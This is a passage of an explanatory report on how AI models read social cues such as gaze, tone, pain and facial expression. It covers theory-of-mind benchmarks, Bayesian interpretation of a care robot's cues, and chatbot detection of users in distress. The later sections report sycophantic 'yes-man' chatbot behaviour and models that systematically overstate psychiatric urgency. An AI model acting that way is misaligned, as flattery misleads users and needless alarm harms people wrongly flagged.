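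The two closed models in the table are small, cheap versions, so NEST provides little evidence about the strongest systems. Kim and colleagues tested larger models on their own benchmark of gaze and gesture. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 42% of the gaze questions and 68% of the gesture questions correctly, compared with 35% and 60% for GPT-5.4 and 30% and 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores are low, but the comparison includes no human score, and software produced most of the answer key. Gemini labelled the gestures and wrote the questions, which may have favoured it. Neither benchmark covers this autumn's newest models.

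Small specialist programs remain useful. Gazelle, a gaze model with about a hundredth of the parameters of Qwen3.5 27B, scored 64.7% on NEST's shared-attention questions, slightly higher than any of the general models but still far below people. Training can also help. When Kim and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for naming the right participants in its reasoning, its score on their benchmark rose from 43% to 53%. A care robot might do best with a specialist program that tracks gaze and movement many times a second and passes the results to a general model.

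### Tone of voice

A model that takes in speech usually has an encoder, which turns the sound into numbers, and a language model, which produces the answer. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for where these models lose information about tone. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, confused, laughing and whispered. A simple classifier identified the style from the encoder's numbers 82–85% of the time. When asked to describe the tone, three of the models answered correctly only 20–54% of the time. One of them, Chroma-4B, labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing. The best of the three, Qwen2.5-Omni, recognised 94% of whispers but fewer than 4% of confused voices, although confusion is the more important cue for a tutoring program to detect.

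These are small open models, but larger ones share the weakness when the cue is subtle. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested whether seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT Realtime, could tell from recordings whether a speaker was in pain. The 51 speakers were recorded while holding a hand in water at 0–4 °C, or in warm water as a control. They read neutral sentences aloud and also stated how much pain they were in. The models scored between 89% and 99.7% when the speakers stated their pain. On the neutral sentences, where only the voice could reveal it, all seven scored between 48% and 50%, which is chance.

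The errors were mostly response bias. Most models answered "no pain" to nearly everything, while GPT Realtime reported pain in 85% of the clips that had none. Twenty labelled examples from the same speaker barely helped. But the voice is weak evidence of pain. A classifier that Li and colleagues trained on 88 acoustic measurements reached 66% accuracy, and one trained on the early layers of Qwen2.5-Omni reached 74%. The models fell well short of that, but no listener should expect near-perfect accuracy from such recordings.

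*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four live voice systems on stronger cues, using synthetic callers who sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic while their words gave no sign of it. When asked directly about the voice, GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably detected the emotion. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash called the frightened speaker frightened in all 20 runs, but it did the same for the calm speaker, so it failed to tell them apart.

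Detecting the emotion did not change what the systems did. Each of the four played an emergency dispatcher calling someone back, and all four ended the call in all five runs when a crying caller insisted that nothing was wrong. The tests were few and the voices were artificial, though human listeners agreed that the emotions were audible.

Words can also override facial cues when a model judges how someone feels. For *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 clips in which the words suggest the wrong feeling, such as a sarcastic "there's no place I would rather be than here". Three models classified the speaker's sentiment as positive or negative from silent video, and their accuracy fell by 46 to 53 points when they were also given the transcript. The researchers chose clips whose wording misleads language models and tested only models with 8 billion parameters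 or fewer, so the drop overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use. However, the same conflict between words and visible cues arises when a care-home resident says "yes, go ahead" and flinches.

### Why a scowl is not anger

FriendBench has an objective answer key, because two people either have met before or they haven't. Emotion has no such key, yet many detectors treat a facial movement as proof of what someone feels. *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues, found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. However, people often feel angry without scowling, and they scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. How they express an emotion also varies with culture, situation and person.

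Suppose a detector finds every scowl and labels it "angry". European law restricts this kind of product in workplaces and schools. In this invented example, a resident is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments, and she scowls in 30% of her angry moments and 10% of the others. She therefore scowls 15 times in anger and 95 times for other reasons. The detector is wrong about six times in seven when it outputs "angry", and it misses 35 of the 50 angry moments. A better camera would not reduce these errors, because the detector already finds every scowl.

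Despite the objection, a scowl is still some evidence of anger. In the example, it raises the chance of anger from 5% to about 14%, and a raised voice or a recent quarrel might raise it much further. The detector should therefore report the scowl and leave its interpretation to a stage that has the context, including an estimate of what the resident believes and wants.

*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, November 2026) starts from the same objection. The benchmark covers ten signals, including hesitation, stress, confusion and disagreement. Trained raters marked where they perceived each signal in recorded conversations, and could mark several at once. A model gets full credit for the right signal and partial credit for a related one. Confusing hesitation with uncertainty, for example, earns 0.66, while confusing it with a more distantly related signal such as scepticism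 earns 0.33. Each correct signal counts for more if more raters perceived it and were confident.

On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the raters, the best general-purpose models on video were Muse Spark 1.3, at 40.9, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, at 40.6. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on their own data scored 44.0, though it had the advantage of learning from the same kind of labels as the test used. Seven of the eight authors work for Interhuman AI. Individual human raters, tested on a sample of the clips, averaged 38.9.

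These results do not show that machines now read stress or hesitation as well as people. The answer key pools the opinions of several raters who had followed the surrounding conversation, whereas the models and the individual raters saw only clips of 5 to 20 seconds. Agreement among the raters was also low, at 0.25 for stress and 0.19 for interest on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a clip contained no signal, individual raters correctly marked nothing only 47% of the time. People looking for signals see too many, and a model that learns from people may do the same.

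### Who gets misread

Detection errors affect some groups more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) records a 2018 incident in which a researcher ran pictures of professional basketball players through software from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The researcher found that both programs attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to White ones. Face++ rated the Black players as angrier even when they were smiling just as much.

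*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) audited five facial-expression models on pictures of children and found a different pattern from earlier results. The models did equally well on Black and White children (accuracies of 0.60 and 0.61) but worse on South Asian children. They labelled 56% of frightened faces as surprised and only 38% as frightened. The hypothesized cause is training on adult faces, few of them South Asian. The error seems to occur in the final step that assigns the label, because the models' internal measurements do distinguish the expressions. If so, developers could correct it without rebuilding the whole model.

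*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examines a huge collection of web images that developers have used to train models. Older people are under-represented among its frightened, sad and surprised faces, and people under 30 among its angry and disgusted ones. The associations are weak, and nobody has shown that they carry over into a particular detector. But a model trained on few images of frightened old people could well mistake a frightened older resident for an angry one, and a robot using that model may then treat her as difficult.

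Models also differ greatly in how consistently they recognize traits across ages and skin tones. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), three open models correctly guessed the age of people over 70 in only 8–32% of pictures and the skin tone of darker-skinned people in 0–5%. Gemini was correct in 40–66% of pictures across the age groups and 78–97% across all skin tones. A model that perceives old faces so poorly is unlikely to read their expressions well, although guessing age and reading expressions are different tasks.

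There is less evidence about culture. Huynh and colleagues found only modest differences between continents in their clips of children. Ravi and colleagues used only English conversations, and every rater in FriendBench lived in the United States, so neither study shows how well a model reads people elsewhere, or how well people there read one another.

The largest gap is disability, since none of the accuracy figures above is broken down by it. Girard and colleagues excluded raters who reported hearing difficulties or an autism diagnosis, so their "human" score leaves out people who may read cues differently. The gap is just as serious for the people a machine observes. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face so much that a frightened person looks blank, and a stroke can leave someone able to smile on only one side. A detector that compares people with these conditions to an average face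 will regularly misread them. It would do better to compare each person with their own usual face and voice. Li and colleagues did this for voices by subtracting each speaker's average from the sound measurements before training their pain classifier.

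## Working out what a cue means

Once the care-home robot has detected the flinch, it has to estimate how likely it is that the resident is unwilling. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives, shows what the answer depends on:

P(state | cue, context) ∝ P(cue | state, context) × P(state | context)

The left side is the probability that a person is in a certain state, given the cue and the context. The right side multiplies how often people in that state produce the cue in that context by how common the state already was in that context. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each possible state's product by the sum of all the products gives the actual probabilities.

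Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of residents who say yes to a lift are unwilling, and that unwilling residents flinch 60% of the time and willing ones 5% of the time. In 1,000 lifts, on average 30 of the 50 unwilling residents and 47.5 of the 950 willing ones will flinch. The chance that a resident who flinches is unwilling is therefore 30/77.5, or about 39%. She is still probably willing, and whether a 39% chance is enough to stop the lift depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

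Now suppose one resident flinches at any touch, so she flinches in 30% of the lifts she is willing to have. The same calculation gives 30/315, or about 9.5%, so the same cue means different things in different people. The table adds two more invented residents.

| Resident | Unwilling, before any cue | Flinches if unwilling | Flinches if willing | Unwilling, after a flinch | Unwilling, after no flinch |
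|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 5% | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2.2% |
| Flinches at any touch | 5% | 60% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Refused a lift yesterday | 20% | 60% | 5% | 75% | 9.5% |
| Has Parkinson's disease and moves little | 5% | 10% | 1% | 34% | 4.6% |

When the resident with Parkinson's disease doesn't flinch, the robot has little evidence that she agrees. If it takes stillness as agreement, it will be wrong about her twice as often as about the typical resident.

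More cues can improve the estimate. A flinch is typically 12 times as common among unwilling residents as among willing ones, so it raises the odds that a resident is unwilling from 1:19 to 12:19. If the resident also glances at the door, and unwilling residents do this four times as often, the odds rise to 48:19, or about 72%. But multiplying is valid only if the two cues are independent among unwilling residents and also among willing ones. A sore shoulder can cause both a flinch and a stiff arm, and a robot that counts them as separate evidence will be too confident.

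The calculation also covers only the states someone has listed. A resident with a sore shoulder may still want the lift to her chair but need the robot's arms in a different place. If the only options are "willing" and "unwilling", the robot can't represent that, the most useful answer.

A robot could learn each resident's flinch rates from her earlier lifts, but only with data on which lifts she had wanted. Suppose she dislikes every lift and flinches each time, but always says yes and never complains. If the robot treats her yes as proof that she was willing, it will record her as someone who flinches at any touch and give her flinches less weight from then on. To correct the record, somebody would have to ask her at a quiet moment how she feels about the lifts.

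### Where the context comes from

Few systems carry out this calculation explicitly, so the theorem is mainly a standard for judging their answers. But some psychologists think people do something similar. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the classic account of theory of mind, in which people have a theory of how mental states lead to actions and use it to infer the state from the action. Researchers have since put this account in Bayesian terms. Other psychologists think people imagine what they would do themselves, or infer a mental state directly from visible features, as a detector does when it labels every scowl "angry".

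A person's beliefs and perceptions affect how likely she is to give a cue. If she thinks she cannot stop the lift, for example, her silence is weak evidence that she is content. If the arms approach from behind, a flinch may show only surprise.

Words need interpreting too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who says "It's a bit hot in here" to someone standing near a closed window, as a polite request to open it. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners expect speakers to cooperate by saying enough, saying what they believe, keeping to the point and being clear. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, the listener looks for an implied meaning, which Grice called an implicature, that would make the remark cooperative.

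"I'm fine" is harder to interpret. Grice distinguished openly flouting a maxim, so that the listener notices, from quietly violating it. A resident who says "I'm fine" through clenched teeth may want the robot to realise she is in pain, or she may be hiding the pain to avoid a fuss. She will welcome a second question if she wants the robot to notice, but it may embarrass her if she is hiding the pain, even if she needs help in both cases. The words alone are weak evidence. If 90% of comfortable residents and 75% of those in pain say "I'm fine", to use invented figures again, the answer lowers a 20% chance of pain only to 17%. The robot has to rely on her voice, her face and what has just happened.

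Larger language models interpret written implicatures much as people do. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models with human readers. For remarks that express a feeling or an attitude, GPT-4's answers accounted for 97% of the variation in the human answers (R² = 0.97). Smaller models matched people less well, and earlier work suggests they tend to take remarks literally.

Small models improve when the prompt explains Grice's theory. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that such a prompt raised three models' irony scores by 15 to 23 percentage points but lowered their deceit scores by 2 to 11 points, perhaps because a listener who presumes cooperation is easier to fool. That would be a drawback when a resident is hiding her pain.

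Norms are also part of the context, because they affect how surprising a cue is. A resident who pulls a towel around herself when a stranger walks in is following an ordinary norm of modesty and has not necessarily changed her mind about the bath. If she does the same when alone with a carer who has bathed her for years, the movement is more likely to mean something is wrong.

Malle and Scheutz hold that place, time, role and relationship activate particular sets of norms, and that these norms form a flexible hierarchy. Concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, serve broader principles, such as politeness, which in turn serve values such as respect. The order changes with the context. In a care-home dining room, for example, respect may mean letting a resident with shaky hands eat with her fingers. A robot would therefore need to work out which norms apply and which matters most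 at the moment. Malle and Scheutz thought that AI could already do this in a limited setting such as elderly home care.

However, a machine must also infer much of the context from cues. *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge the relationship between two people from video and dialogue. It scores each relationship on six scales, including how equal, friendly and lasting it is, because a label such as "parent and child" can describe both a warm, cooperative pair and a hostile one. It scores each person's view of the other separately, since the two may see their relationship differently.

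Each scale had five points, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5 chose the correct point 57% of the time on one set of videos and 59% on another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48% and 55%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because it drafted the answer key and human annotators changed only a quarter of its scores. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But an error about the relationship carries over into the interpretation of every cue that depends on it, such as whether a wife's glance at her husband before she answers shows affection, habit or fear.

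### Written tests

Language models do very well when the cue and its context are already in words. In 2023, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with 1,907 people. In a false-belief test, a character puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the reader has to say where the first character will look. Both the models and the people were almost always right on these tests. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding hints, recognising irony and explaining stories that involve misdirection and complex mental states.

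GPT-4 fell short only on faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when Lisa visits and calls them horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that it could not tell from the story. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead which answer was more likely, it was right for every story. GPT-4 could therefore draw the inference but tended not to state it when asked directly. A care robot with the same tendency might rate a resident as probably unwilling and still report that it cannot tell.

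Llama 2 beat people on the original faux pas test, probably because it leaned towards answering that the speaker did not know. That answer was always correct, so the test could not separate this bias from the ability to tell when a speaker did know. In new versions of the stories, Llama 2 failed to distinguish remarks implying that the speaker knew from remarks that gave no evidence either way.

Tests of emotional intelligence gave similar results. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the original validation studies, many of them students, averaged 56%. The models scored higher on all five tests.

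In one item, a colleague tells you that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects, and he starts to cry. You have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening until he seems calmer, at the risk of being late, and telling him that the meeting is extremely important. The story describes him as "very sad and desperate", so the test-taker has to choose a response but doesn't have to interpret the tears. The correct answers came from experts or psychological theories, and a model trained on huge amounts of text has probably absorbed many of those theories. Schlegel and colleagues did not use the part of one test that covers recognising emotion from nonverbal cues.

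The most extensive of these written tests produced more uneven results. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions from 46 kinds of task. The best models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%, up from 45–55% for the Llama 2 family. Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%.

But the median score was only about 20% on questions about what another person perceives, such as what a scene looks like from their position. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The models had to answer with a letter straight away, so they might have done better with time to reason. A care robot needs this basic ability because it has to determine whether the resident can see its arms before it can distinguish surprise from refusal.

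### Understanding or familiarity with the test

Models may score well partly because the form of the test is familiar from their training data, which is full of the false-belief stories psychologists have used since the 1980s. Tong and colleagues found that most scores on established kinds of task were between 90% and 100%, while many questions in their new tasks had average scores below 60%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second generation of tests, whose makers tried to keep the questions out of the training data. On one of these, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance.

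Tomer Ullman, who co-wrote *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation*, devised a well-known example in 2023. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and the models of the time correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, several models still predicted that she would expect chocolate, although she could see the popcorn.

There are at least three replies to this example. First, people also find such variants hard. In a study by Strachan and colleagues, 757 people tried them and failed on half, although Hu and colleagues note that the models did significantly worse. Second, the models may fail because they don't understand transparent plastic, rather than because they can't work out what people believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent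 bag, though this explanation is weaker for models that take in images. Third, memorised answers cannot explain all of the success, because GPT-4 did about as well on new stories that Strachan and colleagues wrote with the same logic as the published ones.

Schlegel and colleagues also had GPT-4 write new emotional intelligence tests. Human raters judged that 88% of its 105 scenarios did not closely resemble any original. When 467 people took both versions, they scored 62% on the originals and 63% on GPT-4's. This is good evidence that the model had more than stored answers, but weaker evidence that it understands people, because a model can write a good test item if it has learned how such items work.

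Hu and colleagues argue that the dispute mixes up two questions, whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare some models to a program that answers multiplication problems from a lookup table. Each time it fails, somebody adds the missing answer, and its score rises although it never learns to multiply. A company that keeps training its model on published failures may create the same false impression of progress.

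Which question matters depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues want scientists to use "pure" tests, which isolate theory of mind from other demands such as knowing what plastic looks like. But they accept that a model that could harm its users may need to pass the hardest tests, however many other abilities these involve. That seems right for a care robot. If it misjudges what a resident believes because it has misunderstood a mirror, the effect on her is the same as if its theory of mind had failed. The method of computation still matters indirectly, because a lookup table would fail for any resident it didn't cover.

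Written tests also make a cue more prominent than it would be in real life. As Hu and colleagues explain, readers assume that a writer had a reason for mentioning each detail. If the story of the transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste the contents, a reader may think that the label matters after all. The words "she flinched" would likewise imply that the flinch is important.

Personal history is another gap in the research. Because most studies rely on single prompts, Schlegel and colleagues call for more work on whether models can use what they have learned about someone's personality, preferences and background. Their own stories are about strangers, so a model could score 100% on them and still give the same answer for a typical resident and one who flinches at any touch.

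### Using an interpretation

People normally act on what they infer about others, but models do not always do so. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting what someone will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting to it). The researchers had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play would average 1 point a round and random play 0.

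Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 97% of the time, but it fell 0.97 points a round short of perfect play, about as far as random moves would. If it had played the winning reply to each of its own predictions, it would have fallen only 0.05 short. Mixtral, the best of the models, fell 0.54 short. These models are old, and newer ones may not fail at such a simple game.

Later studies test for the same gap in harder tasks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses matched questions about what a character in a single scenario knows or believes, what she will do, and whether her behaviour is reasonable. Comparing the answers can show whether a model that correctly identifies a mental state then uses it to predict and judge behaviour.

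*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) compares two versions of a strategic game. In one, the prompt states what each player knows, and in the other the model has to infer this from the same facts. Most models did much better when the prompt stated it. Models that reason at length before answering typically began by writing out what each player knew, which in effect gave them the easier version.

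AgentViSS, a benchmark from *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, June 2026), tests whether models use visual cues. It adapts 240 scenes from the first season of the television comedy *Friends*. In one, Chandler says he is fine, but his face and posture show that he is low, and Monica responds with support. Models play all the characters for 15 turns. They receive a picture of the group and a portrait of each character, and an image editor can change a character's portrait as the mood shifts.

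In one version of each scene, the model described the pictures in words and then used the description to decide what to say. In the other, it used the pictures directly. The table gives the scores for adapting to the other characters' words and visible signals. A full success earned 100 and a partial one 25.

| Model | Pictures put into words first | Pictures used directly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.8 | 34.1 |
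| Qwen3.5 122B | 61.7 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 47.4 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.4 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 25.6 |
| InternVL3.5 241B | 31.3 | 27.5 |
| Average | 49.6 | 31.2 |

The models were much better at staying in character, averaging 94. The pictures did help, since the models did worse without them.

Human raters scored picture descriptions from four models on a scale of 1 to 3, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 2.94. Yet it gained almost 38 points from putting the pictures into words, more than any other model, so poor perception does not explain its gap. It could describe a sad face accurately when the procedure required it, but made less use of the same face when no description was required. The smaller Qwen models described group pictures poorly, so they probably had trouble with both steps.

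Scenes in which one character seeks information from another were the hardest, with averages of 41.8 and 27.5. That is discouraging for the use of models to interview patients or tutor pupils. Models also scored lower when success depended on a visible state, such as another character being relaxed. They averaged 56.5 on these goals and 77.4 on goals they could reach mainly by talking.

AgentViSS has several limits. Characters in a comedy show their feelings more plainly than most people in a care home, and the scenes represent a single Western setting. The pictures are synthetic stills, so they leave out pauses, shifts of gaze and brief movements such as a flinch. AgentViSS has no human score for comparison, and the seven models tested do not include the newest ones from late 2026.

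The judges were three models, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the first two judged scenes in which they had played the characters themselves. All three agreed on only 56% of the cases in the table. Their instructions may also have widened the gap, because full marks required an explicit analysis of what the character had noticed, and a model that has just described everyone's face is more likely to provide one. Some of the 18-point difference may therefore reflect how openly the models showed their reasoning rather than how well they adapted.

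Even so, AgentViSS and the strategic game both suggest that models do better when they write out an intermediate step. A designer could require the care robot to describe the resident's face and movements, then list what she may believe, feel or want, before it chooses an action. That would also give staff a record to check. But writing a description takes time, and the robot has only about a second once the arms are moving.

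## Deciding what to do when the cue is uncertain

To decide whether a 39% chance that the resident is unwilling should stop the lift, the care robot needs an estimate of the harm each option would do. Suppose that lifting an unwilling resident does 10 units of harm, and that pausing to ask a second time does 1 unit, through the delay and the bother. Suppose also that she always answers the second question truthfully.

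If *p* is the chance that she is unwilling, lifting her without asking has an expected loss of 10*p*, while asking has a loss of 1 whatever she answers. The robot should therefore ask when 10*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 10%. This threshold is the loss from asking divided by the loss from an unwanted lift.

By this rule, the robot lifts a typical resident who doesn't flinch, since the chance that she is unwilling is only about 2%, and asks first if she does flinch. For the resident who flinches at any touch, the chance after a flinch is 9.5%, just below the threshold, so the robot lifts her without asking. If the care home sets the harm of an unwanted lift at 12 instead, the threshold falls to 8.3% and the robot asks her first.

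The table gives the approximate results of 1,000 lifts for each of the four invented residents.

| Resident | Lifts she doesn't want | Pauses (harm 10) | Unwanted lifts that go ahead (harm 10) | Pauses (harm 12) | Unwanted lifts that go ahead (harm 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50 | 78 | 20 | 78 | 20 |
| Flinches at any touch | 50 | 0 | 50 | 315 | 20 |
| Refused a lift yesterday | 200 | 160 | 80 | 1,000 | 0 |
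| Has Parkinson's disease and moves little | 50 | 15 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

When the harm is 10, the robot never asks the resident who flinches at any touch, and all 50 of her unwanted lifts go ahead. This happens because the home applies one threshold to all residents, even though the same physical cue can mean different things in different people. Nobody chose to protect her consent less than other people's. By the home's own figures, asking her after a flinch would be only 0.05 units worse than not asking, which is a weak reason to ignore every flinch she makes. The resident with Parkinson's disease does almost as badly under both figures, and to protect her equally, the home would have to ask her even when she stays still.

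How much worse an unwanted lift is than a pause is a moral judgment that someone has to make and defend. No study of residents could establish that it is 10 times as bad rather than 12. Developers make this judgment even if they never choose a number. A developer who makes the robot stop only when refusal is more likely than not has set the threshold at 50%, which in effect treats an unwanted lift as only twice as bad as a pause.

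The people affected may also disagree about the figure. A manager may think mainly of the morning schedule, while a resident who was once assaulted may rate an unwanted touch far above 12. The home could let her set her own figure, or tell the robot to always ask her first. Even for the typical resident, asking before every lift makes sense if an unwanted lift is more than about 46 times as bad as a pause.

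A robot that lifted people only when it was certain they consented would never lift anyone, and residents also want to get out of bed. The objection that consent shouldn't be weighed against a few seconds' delay is therefore more persuasive as a reason to limit the calculation than to abandon it. For example, a home could require the robot to stop at every flinch, whatever the estimated probability, and accept 315 pauses for one resident.

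### Distress in chatbot conversations

Chatbots face the same decision on a far larger scale. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Some of them are in danger, and in a typed conversation the chatbot can judge this only from their words, the subjects they raise and how these change over time.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.5 million people out of a billion. It also estimates that an update in October 2025 reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

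These are relative reductions, so they don't show how many poor responses remained. OpenAI also defined the desired behaviour itself. Clinicians separately reviewed 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But across all the sensitive topics they rated, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

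OpenAI trained the chatbot using detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies. OpenAI had also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before it answers.

OpenAI's 2026 work concentrated on context. A request for help with a letter to one's family is ordinary, but it may indicate a risk of suicide if the user wrote an hour ago that nobody would miss her. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect such remarks within a conversation. For remarks in separate conversations, another model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

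In internal tests of hard cases about suicide and self-harm, these changes improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistaken note could distort how the model interprets everything the user writes next, much as the label "difficult" can distort a carer's view of a resident.

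According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI said in October 2026 that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. The company's newest test, MentalHealthBench, covers 1,215 synthetic conversations, more than half of them about everyday matters. When a cue is uncertain, a model must be able to ask for the right context and judge how urgent the situation is. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that models still have trouble with both.

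### Why most alarms would be false

OpenAI doesn't publish the error rates of its detectors, so consider a hypothetical detector that flags 90% of the people in danger (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). Suppose that 0.15% of users are in danger, as OpenAI's estimate might suggest.

Out of a million users, 1,500 are in danger. The detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 alarms are right.

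This detector is still very informative, since an alarm raises the chance of danger from 0.15% to 12%. Most alarms are false only because so few people are in danger. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose a stricter cut-off raised specificity to 99.9% and lowered sensitivity to 60%. About 47% of alarms would then be correct, but the detector would miss 600 of the 1,500 people in danger instead of 150.

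Context can make an alarm more likely to be correct without this sacrifice. If 5% of users whose earlier conversations contained warning signs are now in danger, about 83% of the original detector's alarms about them would be correct. This is the strongest argument for something like safety summaries, provided the summaries are accurate.

How often the detector runs also affects how many people it wrongly flags. The calculation assumes one verdict per user per week. If the detector instead judged each message separately, with independent errors and a 1% chance of a false alarm per message, someone who sent 50 harmless messages would have a 39% chance of being flagged at least once.

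The 0.15% is also uncertain. It comes from OpenAI's own detection methods and counts people who show explicit signs, so it leaves out people in danger who hide it and includes some who are not in danger. If the true share were twice as high, still only about 21% of the hypothetical detector's alarms would be correct.

A test's average score can also hide failures on rare cases. *HealthBench*, an OpenAI test, contains 5,000 health conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 of these as concerning mental health, and only about 15 of those (4.5%) as suicidal crises. A model could fail all 15 with almost no effect on its average score.

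### Gentle and drastic responses

The hypothetical detector raises about 7.4 false alarms for every correct one. A response is therefore worthwhile only if its benefit to a person in danger is more than 7.4 times its harm to a person who isn't. A gentle question easily passes this test. If the chatbot asks whether the user is safe, someone who was only venting about work loses a few seconds, while someone in danger may be led to seek help.

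Sending the police to her door is very different, because they would make more than seven mistaken visits for each correct one. The visits could frighten or humiliate people, and could harm some of those who really are in danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still said in 2025 that it may be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person is seriously discussing suicide and the company can't reach the parents. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* noted that OpenAI had not yet settled which authorities it would call or how strong the evidence would have to be.

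A sensible system would therefore have several thresholds. It could change its tone at the slightest sign of distress, ask a direct question when the signs are stronger, and involve other people only when it has much better evidence. Even gentle responses have drawbacks, however. If a chatbot answers every sad remark with the same hotline number, people may learn to skip over it, or stop confiding in the chatbot.

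Current models tend to overstate urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) gave each model 112 invented psychiatric cases and asked how soon the person needed care. The options were routine care or an assessment within a week, within 24–48 hours, or immediately. The models missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. Of their 786 errors, 763 were too urgent. They were right about only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week.

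The models ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order but set different thresholds between the levels. In signal detection terms, they differed more in response bias than in discrimination. Weilnhammer and colleagues derived a correction for each model from one set of messages and applied it to new messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the models caught as many emergencies as before. Developers may be able to reduce needless alarm without improving the models' discrimination, although nobody has shown that the corrections work on new cases.

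A system also cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to identify uncertain cases. The models rated their confidence "high" in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. They also had an easier task than a deployed chatbot, because each message contained every fact needed for the decision. A real user may reveal the most important fact only late in the conversation, or not at all.

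Some models recognise danger but respond incompletely. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and set out what a good reply should do in each case. When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step towards getting help 35.3% of the time. In a sample of 200 conversations with such omissions, the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5%.

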